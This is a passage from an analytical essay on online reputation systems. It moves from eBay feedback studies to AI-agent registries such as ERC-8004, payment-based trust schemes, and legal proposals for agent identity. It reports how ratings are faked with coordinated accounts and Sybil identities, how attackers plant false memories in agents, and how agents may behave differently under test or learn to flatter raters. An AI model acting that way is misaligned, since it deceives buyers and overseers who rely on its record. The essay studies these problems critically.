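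The researchers also tested how negative feedback affects new sellers. They bought lots from three of the new names, left one or two negative comments on each, and then offered 35 more matched pairs. Sellers without negative comments sold 46 per cent of their lots and sellers with them sold 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Prices did not differ measurably either. The researchers thought most buyers had looked only at the overall score, without clicking through to the comments.

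Other evidence suggests that bad ratings hurt sellers once buyers see them. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed individual eBay sellers over time. When a seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster and had much less effect. In an earlier version of the study, cited by Resnick and colleagues, the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003, so the punishment in the theory depends on such details of page design.

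The study also found behaviour that fits the worry about sellers who plan to quit. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to exploit their good reputations before quitting, while others may have been running a failing business, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. The 2004 version, by Cabral and Hortacsu, adds that departing sellers may return under new identities, and that some sellers had built up a score by buying things. Because eBay counted ratings from both purchases and sales, newcomers could shorten their wait for a reputation by buying a few cheap items.

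### Why the ratings themselves went wrong

All of these theories need accurate reports, but raters have their own reasons for what they write. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) studied about 700,000 eBay transactions in seven countries from 2006 and 2007, when each side could see the other's rating as soon as it appeared. About 70 per cent of traders left feedback. If the two sides had decided independently, both would have left ratings in 49 per cent of sales, but they did so in 64 per cent.

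Much of this was ordinary courtesy, but sellers also retaliated. When both sides left a poor rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with one of their own within a day, but took about three days to give a negative rating to a buyer who had rated them positively. Buyers could anticipate retaliation, and those who complained about a seller who had rated them positively had usually waited until the seller could no longer respond. Others presumably did not complain at all, which would leave too few complaints on the record.

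Bolton and colleagues compared two fixes. Under blind feedback, neither side sees the other's rating in time to react to it. The other fix, which eBay adopted in 2007, lets buyers add separate, one-way ratings of the seller. Laboratory experiments indicated that such changes produce more accurate information, more trust and more efficient trade. Removing reciprocity completely would have discouraged people from reporting deals that went well, because they did so partly in the expectation of a kind word in return.

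Ratings can lose their meaning even without threats. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. One of their datasets, described in a presentation by Filippas and colleagues, covers more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years in an online labour market. Better service could explain part of the rise. In an earlier version, however, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) argued that raters feel pressure to give above-average marks to avoid harming the person they are rating. Each generous mark raises the average, so the next rater has to be more generous still. Ratings deter bad conduct because a low one can harm the person rated, but the same harm makes raters reluctant to give low ratings.

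Ratings can still help against sellers who are always careless or dishonest. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and calculated that ratings would correctly identify a seller's type more than 95 per cent of the time after 25 transactions. Ratings help less against a seller who behaves well long enough to build trust and then steals, or who changes names before being identified.

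Honest ratings can mislead too when customers have different tastes. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) models such customers choosing between two products or buying neither. Ratings can leave them better off than having no ratings, but can also leave them worse off, because some switch away from the product that would have suited them. In the model, it helps to show each customer only the ratings of people with similar tastes.

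Sellers can also pay other people to praise them. Language models can now write this praise for almost nothing, but if a marketplace accepts reviews only from buyers, each fake review still requires an order.

### What marketplaces add to ratings

Commercial marketplaces rarely depend on ratings alone, so their success is weak evidence that ratings alone would be enough. They can also check identities, which makes it harder for an offender to return under a new name. Gatta and colleagues note that platforms may require a verified means of payment or business credentials, which are harder to replace than a username. A platform can also exclude an offender, who then has to wait longer to earn again, and keep the transaction history that helps it recognise the same offender later.

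Refunds and escrow reduce what a cheat can keep. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Auction sites offered escrow early on, but Resnick and colleagues report that people seldom used it. Friedman and Resnick thought it added significant costs to each sale, and they also warned that insurance makes people less careful. Refunds can also give buyers a way to cheat. Bolton and colleagues heard of buyers who received their goods and, two months later, asked their card company to take the payment back.

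eBay also changed who could leave a rating. In 1996 any member could comment on any other. By 2000 the site accepted comments only about actual transactions, and from 2005 it disregarded ratings from users who left soon afterwards or refused to take part in resolving a dispute. Each of these rules needed an operator with the power to enforce it.

Developers are trying to reproduce some of these tools for AI agents without relying on a central operator. ERC-8183, a draft standard proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts or rejects the agent's work. This limits what the agent can steal if the evaluator is honest. The older ERC-8004 standard gives an agent a lasting identifier, but Gatta and colleagues point out that the identifier does not have to be linked to a verified person or company.

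## What happened when open reputation registries for agents were built?

ERC-8004, the standard for agent registries on public blockchains, has no operator that can disregard suspect ratings or exclude sellers, as eBay can. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate one. By mid-May 2026 the registries on three blockchains held about 155,000 ratings. Hardly any came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent, and most came from accounts that shared a source of funds with other reviewers.

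### How ERC-8004 works

The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can transfer or sell. The token points to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it.

The reputation registry stores only a number, two short labels chosen by the reviewer (such as "uptime" or "quality"), and a mark if the reviewer later withdraws the rating. A fuller review, with any proof of payment, is kept in a separate file off the blockchain, and the registry does not check it. Anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators may rate it, but an owner can get around this rule by opening another account.

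An early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) was stricter about who could leave feedback. When an agent accepted a task, it also authorised that client to leave feedback. This would have blocked feedback from strangers with a grudge, but an agent could still have authorised accounts that its own owner controlled.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having a validator with money at stake repeat the task. It is not yet part of the official deployment. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain services company Alchemy, reports that developers withdrew it for rework, while the other two registries run on more than twenty networks.

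Payment is handled outside the registries. Many agents use x402, a protocol in which a website responds to a request with a price and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. An intermediary then settles the payment on a blockchain, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. A reviewer can cite the payment as evidence of a real transaction.

### What the first months of data show

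*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xihan Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in January and February to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
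| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's average score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent pointed to no file, as did 37 per cent on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a file, but a single template describing a trading agent accounted for 49,187 registrations, nearly all on that chain. Some bulk registration was harmless. For example, an account associated with one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

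The 3, 4 and 15 per cent figures count any agent whose valid file lists a service, whether or not the service works. The study's summary calls these services "live", but the true share of working agents may be lower. Registrations have since passed 550,000, according to an October 2026 figure cited in *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), but the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are in use.

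Reviewers might have dealt with the agents without attaching any proof. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Base by checking whether reviewers had made at least one transfer, to anyone, of the kind x402 uses. About 94 per cent had not. Some of them may have used a free service or paid in another way, but the finding makes it unlikely that most ratings followed a purchase.

The scores were also hard to compare. Some reviewers used the score field to record an agent's revenue in dollars. Even among ratings labeled "review", some were out of 5 and others out of 100. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated.

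### How the study flagged coordinated reviewers

A new blockchain account normally needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account.

This method could flag innocent people. Many users get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs running on the blockchain), but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts, and the paper describes no exclusion for those. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore be grouped together, as could two customers of a service that sends its users a little currency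 for fees. The flagged percentages show how many reviewers shared a funding source, and some of those reviewers may have been independent.

The method can also miss coordinated accounts, because it leaves out those funded through a contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions.

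The largest groups probably did not arise by chance. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. They rated only 312 agents, and 73 per cent of their scores were exactly 70. This group wrote most of the chain's ratings even if the study wrongly flagged many small reviewers.

Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The mass ratings on BNB Smart Chain may therefore have served to make agents look busy rather than to raise their scores.

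### Why an average is easy to move

ERC-8004 sets no practical upper limit on a score, so a single rating can raise an agent's average a lot. Suppose an agent has 20 ratings that average 70, for a total of 1,400, and its owner wants an average of 90. For 21 ratings to average 90, they must add up to 1,890, so one more rating of 490 is enough.

If software that reads the registry caps each rating at 100, the owner needs 40 perfect ratings to raise the agent's average from 70 to 90 across 60 ratings. At the median fees in the study, these would cost about 11 cents on Base and $2.20 on Ethereum. Damaging a rival costs less, because eight ratings of zero would lower the same agent's average from 70 to 50.

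Most real agents are easier targets because they have few ratings, averaging between two and seven depending on the chain. The median rated agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, which is why the costs in the table are low.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which a single extreme rating cannot move far. However, an owner with many accounts can still outvote honest reviewers. In the example, 21 perfect ratings would raise the median to 100 and cost about 6 cents on Base. The researchers therefore also recommend limiting the influence of each person or organisation, however many accounts it has. This requires a way to identify accounts controlled by the same person or organisation.

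### What the designers left to others

De Rossi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scoring under ERC-8004 "will likely occur off-chain", where specialised services would rate agents. The registry has an averaging function, but its designers never offered a plain average as a trust score. Users must specify which reviewers to include, and the specification warns that unfiltered averages invite Sybil attacks. Singh says that people who discussed the proposal feared a single official score would encourage monopoly and gaming.

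This is a fair defence of the standard, but it leaves buyers without a usable score. Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate reviewers did not yet exist. Any such service would have to work with the same ratings. Singh suggests keeping only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. On Base, only 770 of the 122,798 ratings claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers had written all but 57 of those.

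The registry could verify each payment before accepting a rating, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. But an owner can pay one of their own accounts from another and lose only the transaction fee. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for an x402 payment at 1.7 cents. A fake review would then cost roughly two cents on Base, which is several times more than before but still very little.

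So far there has been little money to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total, though that is still 259 times the median cost of shifting a score. The researchers did not examine whether anyone had lost money because of a false rating.

### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

Two older results explain why better ways of calculating reputation scores are not enough. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a participant in a network can only check whether two identities belong to different parties by testing them, for example by making each solve a computing puzzle. Someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass any number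 of them. Asking accepted members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, because false members can vouch for more false members. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about coordination among participants and the equality of their resources.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that an attacker can defeat any rule that calculates reputations purely from the pattern of who trusts whom, without giving any participant a special position. The only exceptions are trivial rules that give everyone the same score.

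An attacker could copy the entire network with fake accounts, giving every real agent and reviewer a fake counterpart and repeating every rating among the fakes. A rule that scores agents only by the pattern of ratings must give the fake copy of the best agent the same score as the original. At the median fee, copying every rating on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

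The proof does not apply to a rule that calculates reputation starting from a particular participant. A buyer who starts with the parties it already trusts can ignore the copied network, because none of those parties is connected to it. The attacker then has to build a connection, which a designer can try to make difficult. Designers can also require deposits, or credentials showing that each reviewer is a different person.

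In 2003, researchers at Stanford designed EigenTrust, an early system of this kind, for file-sharing networks. It gives more weight to the opinions of participants whom others trust, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Part of the weight always goes back to a few members trusted from the start, so a ring of fake accounts that praise one another gains little unless someone outside the ring trusts them. Everyone sees the same scores, which depend on the choice of those first members. A newcomer has no score until an existing member deals with it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that EigenTrust also assumes fairly stable identities and does not account for agents whose code changes.

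### Ratings based on the buyer's own payments

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle presented in November 2026, uses payment records instead of reviews. Their dataset contains 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. About 163,000 buyers paid about 50,000 providers a total of $6.1 million, and the median payment was one cent.

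To rate an unfamiliar provider, Anduin starts with the providers the buyer already pays. It finds their other customers and checks whether those customers also pay the unfamiliar provider. It treats each payment relationship as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The rating is the maximum flow, the most that could run through the pipes from the buyer to the unfamiliar provider.

In one example, a buyer has paid $4 to a provider it knows. Another customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third customer has paid $1 to each. The new provider's rating is the maximum flow from the buyer to it, which is $4 because all of the flow must pass through the buyer's $4 link to the known provider. Many providers tie under this rule, so the researchers also tested a version that increases the link's capacity according to how many of these customers pay the new provider. Two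 do here, so the capacity and the rating both rise to $8.

An attacker can create a thousand fake customers for its own provider and move money among them for little more than the fees. These payments affect the buyer's ratings only if the fake customers also pay providers that the buyer uses. The attacker does not get back what it pays those providers. Ramji and colleagues proved that the attacker's rating cannot exceed that amount, however many identities it creates.

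They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. The widened version ranked the buyer's actual next choice first in 22.8 per cent of cases. A standard method, which counts how many similar customers use a provider, did about as well at 23.2 per cent. But an attacker would have to spend only $358 to put a fake provider first for all 813 buyers under the standard method, compared with $8,259 under Anduin, which is 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent in 90 days.

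The protection is much weaker for a single wealthy buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place in its rankings for $291. A $500 order from that buyer to the fake provider would cover the cost of the attack. Appearing somewhere in the top 25 for all 813 buyers would cost $554, which is also much cheaper than ranking first for all of them.

The test measured whether Anduin could predict what buyers would pay for, not whether the service was good. A payment counts in a provider's favour even if the customer was cheated. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that earns a rating from genuine payments by serving people well for a month and then starts cheating.

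Newcomers are at a disadvantage. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start with a list of approved providers. A new provider stays unrated for a given buyer until it receives a payment from another customer that shares a provider with that buyer. An honest provider with a better service may wait a long time for that payment, especially if other agents also choose by rating.

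### A limit on the money at risk

AgentValve, the protocol that Zhang, Luo and Kate propose, uses a similar network to decide whether a payment may go through. Each link shows how much money one agent is willing to risk on another. A $5 payment needs one or more routes from buyer to seller with a combined unused capacity of at least $5. The protocol transfers the money and reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result or a deadline passes.

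A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link worth $5 from the buyer to the seller. A neutral report only frees the capacity. A bad report permanently removes it from every link on the route, so agents that connected the buyer to a cheat lose some of their ability to connect others.

This limits what honest agents can lose at any one time. If only two links connect honest agents to a group of dishonest ones, and each link has a capacity of $10, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group, whether it contains four identities or 10,000. When the researchers added fake identities in their tests, the amount at risk stayed within the limit, whereas under a policy that simply counted good reports, it grew in proportion to the number of fake identities.

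The limit applies at any one moment, but total losses over time can exceed it. If a buyer does not notice a fraud before the deadline, the protocol treats the result as neutral and frees the capacity, so the seller can cheat again. Good reports also add capacity, so a patient seller can build up trust before stealing.

Dishonest buyers can also do damage by giving bad reports on honest sellers. Zhang, Luo and Kate proved a limit on this damage that depends on how long routes can be. If a route can have at most six links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents. A refund would make the attack cheaper. A buyer can also tie up capacity without filing a bad report, by letting the deadline pass and reserving the same route again.

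The protocol would currently refuse many honest payments. The researchers tried 100 payments on a network of 1,055 agents built from Ethereum transactions. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them by any route, and the protocol approved only 50, even with generous limits on the length and number of routes. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, it approved all 100 under the same limits. Approving a payment by the simplest route would also cost between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment is one cent.

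AgentValve charges new providers a non-refundable entry fee. A provider that pays $10 gets a link with $10 of capacity from a TrustRoot, one of a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and can then accept small orders. Splitting the fee among many identities gains nothing, because the total capacity stays the same. An honest provider that keeps 5 per cent of each order as profit would need twenty $10 orders to earn the fee back. New buyers pay no fee, but they must make their first purchase from a provider that has a direct link from a TrustRoot with enough unused capacity.

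## Does an AI agent have a stable identity for a reputation to attach to?

Suppose Larkspur's shopping agent has placed 4,000 orders and shops have complained about 40 of them, or 1 per cent. Larkspur then moves the agent to a cheaper model, rewrites its instructions, clears its memory of past disputes and gives it a new payment tool. The agent keeps its name and key, so its signatures still verify. If shops complain about 5 per cent of the new version's orders, its first 200 orders will add about 10 complaints. The agent's record will then show 50 complaints in 4,200 orders, or 1.2 per cent, about a quarter of the new version's true rate.

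The old ratings describe software that no longer runs. They still provide some information about Larkspur, such as whether it pays refunds, and Larkspur has future business to lose. A marketplace could count only the latest 200 orders, but a few unlucky ones could badly hurt an honest operator. It could also restart the record at every update, but an operator that updated its agent monthly would be treated as a newcomer every month.

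### The argument that agents cannot carry a reputation

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation cannot govern language-model agents. They describe reputation as a feedback loop with eight preconditions and argue that agents undermine all of them.

| Precondition | What it requires | Why agents are said to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The party rated before is the party trading now | The name stays fixed while the parts behind it change |
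| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | New instructions or a new model can change conduct overnight |
| Iteration | The same parties deal repeatedly | An operator can replace the agent between deals |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember | Operators can wipe an agent's memory, and attackers can plant false entries |
| Observability | Others can see conduct or learn of it reliably | An agent may behave differently under test |
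| Sanction sensitivity | A bad name hurts the rated party | Punishment causes no pain and leaves the model unchanged |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Copies and new names cost almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Each agent works separately and does not learn from another's fate |

Hu and colleagues cite a threshold for observability from evolutionary theory. Cooperation can last only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the partner. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, people must know their partner's reputation more than a third of the time.

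Hu and colleagues trace the failures to four features of agents. An agent is made of replaceable parts, its character depends on its instructions, its memory is stored outside the model, and anyone with access can copy the agent. They cite research in which telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic, and an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98 per cent success rate.

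These features also create opportunities for fraud. An operator can build a good reputation with one configuration and then switch to another. A rival can query a trusted agent many times, train a replica on the answers, and profit from the resemblance. An agent can also complete thousands of small honest deals within hours and then cheat on a large one.

Hu and colleagues propose replacing ratings with controls set in advance, which they call harnesses. A cryptographic record would bind the agent's identity to its exact configuration. Software would continuously monitor the agent and restrict or stop it if it broke its declared limits. In Marta's case, a hard limit of 400 euros would block the purchase of the 900-euro lens, whereas a bad rating would come only after she had paid.

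But somebody has to write each limit beforehand, and the agents that hoarded goods at The RealReal were using a permitted feature. Limits also don't help a shop judge which of two permitted agents does better work. Hu and colleagues' own plan keeps some role for ratings, since any change of model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a "reputation reset". Elsewhere they write that an identity can't realistically reflect every such change in real time, which is a problem for their plan too.

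### Does a sanction need someone who suffers?

According to Hu and colleagues, all eight preconditions ultimately depend on having a body. Social exclusion activates brain regions involved in physical pain, and people cannot discard their faces and start again. An obvious objection is that firms have reputations but no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that a firm's shareholders lose money, its executives face prosecution and its employees lose their jobs.

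They are right about firms, but the same reply applies to Larkspur. If shops refuse its agents, its owners lose money, so a sanction can attach to one name even when someone else bears the loss.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the end of the chain may take the blame for acts they barely controlled. They also expect some agents to have no principal, for instance because their owners abandoned them or because they earn enough to pay for their own computing. If this forecast is correct, reputation will cover fewer agents. But that doesn't mean reputation fails for agents backed by a solvent operator, so their claim that it is "structurally inapplicable" goes too far.

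They also rightly reply that even if models are becoming more stable, an operator can still swap a well-behaved model for another, and that learning from experience makes an agent's conduct change faster. Their argument that human identity differs in kind, because nobody can copy a person or reset one to an earlier state, is less convincing. That difference matters for evading punishment, but how well a record predicts conduct is a matter of degree, and researchers could measure it for agents as they have for eBay sellers.

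A sanction can also work without any suffering, because buyers protect themselves by avoiding a bad agent. If operators keep only the configurations that earn money, the behaviour that buyers encounter will change. Training similarly adjusts a model towards behaviour that scored well. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that incentives can influence any system that pursues a goal and changes its behaviour when something hinders that goal. Even a model that no longer learns can take a penalty into account if its instructions or memory mention the penalty when it decides.

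This mechanism's weakness is that it favours whatever the ratings measure. Hu and colleagues note that models trained on human approval learned to flatter people. An operator who tunes an agent on its ratings may likewise make it better at collecting ratings than at serving customers.

### Do agents cooperate more when reputations are visible?

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, put 20 agents running GPT-4o mini through three situations where each could gain by letting others down. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two cheats earned 1 each, while a cheat paired with a cooperator earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. In another situation, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, they invested money with a partner who could break a promise about sharing the proceeds.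 With the full reputation system, agents wrote and scored assessments of one another, passed on gossip, and decided whom to deal with again. The table shows cooperation averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
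| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The effect is large, but reputations also determined who dealt with whom, so agents may have done better by avoiding cheats as well as by protecting their own reputations. Some agents were also instructed at the start to care about the group.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *CoopEval*. They tested six models in four games and told each to maximise its own points. In the reputation condition, each player met a random new partner every round, saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds, and had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round. On a scale where 0 means that everyone cheats and 100 that everyone cooperates, the average score rose from 7 without any mechanism to 32 with reputations. It reached 59 when the same players met repeatedly, 70 when they could delegate their choice to a mediator, and 80 when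 they could sign binding contracts.

In another version, players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. In principle, this helps them distinguish a cheat from a player who refused to help a cheat. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes similar rules for judging an action partly by the recipient's reputation. The score in this version was only 23, down from 32, but the margins of error, about 10 and 14 points, are wide enough that the drop could be chance.

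The details fit the economic theory poorly. In 80 to 100 per cent of cases, models cheated partners who had just cheated. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, whereas in Friedman and Resnick's model newcomers are treated worse than players with a good record. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable.

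Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. Cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent under repeated play, mediation and contracts, which supports the idea that selection can work without suffering. They could not apply the method to reputation, because players in that setting changed partners every round.

An agent might also be good at using other agents' records without protecting its own. *SODE* (2026) tests these abilities separately. It pairs an agent with strangers whose public scores are high, medium or low, and then varies whether others can see the agent's choices. A reputation market needs agents with both abilities, unless operators respond to ratings on their agents' behalf.

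It also needs agents that report bad conduct. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which written gossip sustained cooperation among self-interested agents. But in Ren and colleagues' energy-saving game, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that language models judging reputation tend to be too forgiving to reliably prevent exploitation. A market in which agents write the reviews could therefore have too few complaints, as Bolton and colleagues found on eBay.

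None of this tests the Larkspur case, because neither Ren and colleagues nor Tewolde and colleagues swapped the model behind an established record. Hu and colleagues make a similar objection to the study by Ren and colleagues. The experiments show that agents can respond to reputations when identities stay fixed.

### Rating the operator or the model version

The main alternative is to rate something more stable than the agent. A record for the agent's principal, Marta, would show whether she pays her bills, but she may buy a camera only once in ten years, and we can't infer much about the software she uses from her honesty.

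The operator, Larkspur, is a better candidate because it handles thousands of orders, controls the configuration, can pay refunds, and survives each update. Its record would partly measure how carefully it makes changes. But that record would also average good products with bad ones, and a dishonest owner could close the company and open another.

A record for the model version would pool evidence from many operators. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on models from three families, so one shop's report of a fault could warn thousands of others. But the same model can behave well under one operator's instructions and badly under another's. A registry could therefore show Larkspur's complaints over 4,200 orders, to help shops judge the company, and its complaints over the 200 since the last update, to help them judge the software.

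The second figure is meaningful only if somebody knows when the software changes. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose combining two kinds of fingerprint with a cryptographic identity and a signed link to a responsible human. The first fingerprint is a hash, a short code computed from the model's files. The second is behavioural, a set of performance measurements that software compares over time with what the operator declared. The proposal is meant to catch an operator who registers one model, earns a good record with it, and then secretly runs another.

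A hash identifies a file, but it does not prove that this file produced the answer a shop received. Special hardware can supply such evidence, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their scheme will work widely. Their scheme therefore relies more on the behavioural check. Hu and colleagues regard zero-knowledge proofs as the most serious current effort. Such proofs would let an operator show that it is running the declared configuration without revealing the details.

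Updates cause problems for both fingerprints. Any update, however small, changes a hash completely, so the hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. If the hash also covered the agent's memory, it would change after almost every conversation.

A behavioural fingerprint can tolerate small changes, but detecting a larger one takes many observations. Suppose a marketplace raises an alarm whenever Larkspur gets four or more complaints in 100 orders. If the true complaint rate is still 1 per cent, each batch of 100 has about a 2 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, each batch has about a 74 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. By then several shops have had bad orders, and the alarm doesn't show whether the cause was a clumsy update or a deliberate swap. It would also miss an agent that behaved normally until it received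 one very large order.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, legal scholars and a philosopher, distinguish two purposes an identity can serve. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human principal. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can direct incentives at the AIs themselves.

They think thin identity is necessary but not sufficient. A principal may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have taken reasonable care and still failed to foresee what the agent did. They want the law to be able to act against the AI as well as its principal, much as it can punish both an employee who commits a crime and the employer.

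A penalty has to fall on the right unit to work. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one won't deter either of them. AI copies raise the same problem, because a swarm of seventeen might pursue one shared goal or seventeen competing ones, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

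The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued, and its owners' names would be on record. An AI manager would hold the master key and issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100. A shop would check each permission against a public registry. The law would treat anything done with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not avoid responsibility by blaming the AI that used it.

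Arbel and colleagues expect stable units to emerge because AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals. Suppose one AI holds the key and wants to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while a second AI wants to send the user to Copenhagen. The first AI would be foolish to give the second full control, but could let it book the taxi to the airport. More generally, managers should share broad powers only with AIs whose goals match their own. A-corps that misjudge this will waste their assets and fail. The survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals, so nobody would have to decide in advance what counts as one AI.

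The prediction relies on an analogy with human firms and could fail for several reasons. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AIs may not know their own goals or be able to judge those of others. The prediction would then depend mostly on selection, and failing A-corps could injure many people before they disappeared. Selection also favours profitable A-corps, and honesty is more profitable only if victims and courts catch enough of the dishonesty.

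The human owners are another source of instability. An owner could replace the managing AI and leave the A-corp's name and record intact, which would recreate the Larkspur problem inside a company. An owner could also withdraw the assets and close the company. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp with little money has little to lose, although courts could sometimes hold the owners personally liable. They expect registration and capital costs to discourage people from creating A-corps in bulk. Those costs would have to be high enough to deter a cheat from starting again, which would also burden honest newcomers.

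Voluntary adoption would leave further gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer may prefer a partner who cannot be identified. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require A-corps for AIs that act in public and to require businesses to check their credentials.

### Personhood as a practical tool

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) start from agents that have no owner to hold responsible. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society assigns because doing so is useful. The bundle can be small, so an AI could be sued without having a vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it was conscious. But it would need to be "addressable", meaning that others could find it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it.

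Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so courts can seize the ship and sell it to pay a claim. By analogy, a court could seize an ownerless AI's funds or suspend its registration. Leibo and colleagues also describe the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave to trade with. The fund capped the owner's liability. A modern version would require each agent to have capital or insurance to cover the harm it might cause.

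Unlike a ship, which has only one hull, an AI could copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues therefore say that institutions must artificially rebuild the "identity friction" that bodies and social ties provide for people. One design would give each agent a lasting identifier, backed by a deposit and tied to a human operator where one exists. Another would define an agent by its role, such as the assistant a particular company supervises. If that agent caused harm, its supervisors could also face sanctions.

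The role-based design works better with replaceable parts, because the role and its supervisors can remain when the model changes. Either design could give a cheated shop something to claim against, but ratings earned by the old model would not reliably predict what the new one will do.

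## Why did certificates for individuals not become general?

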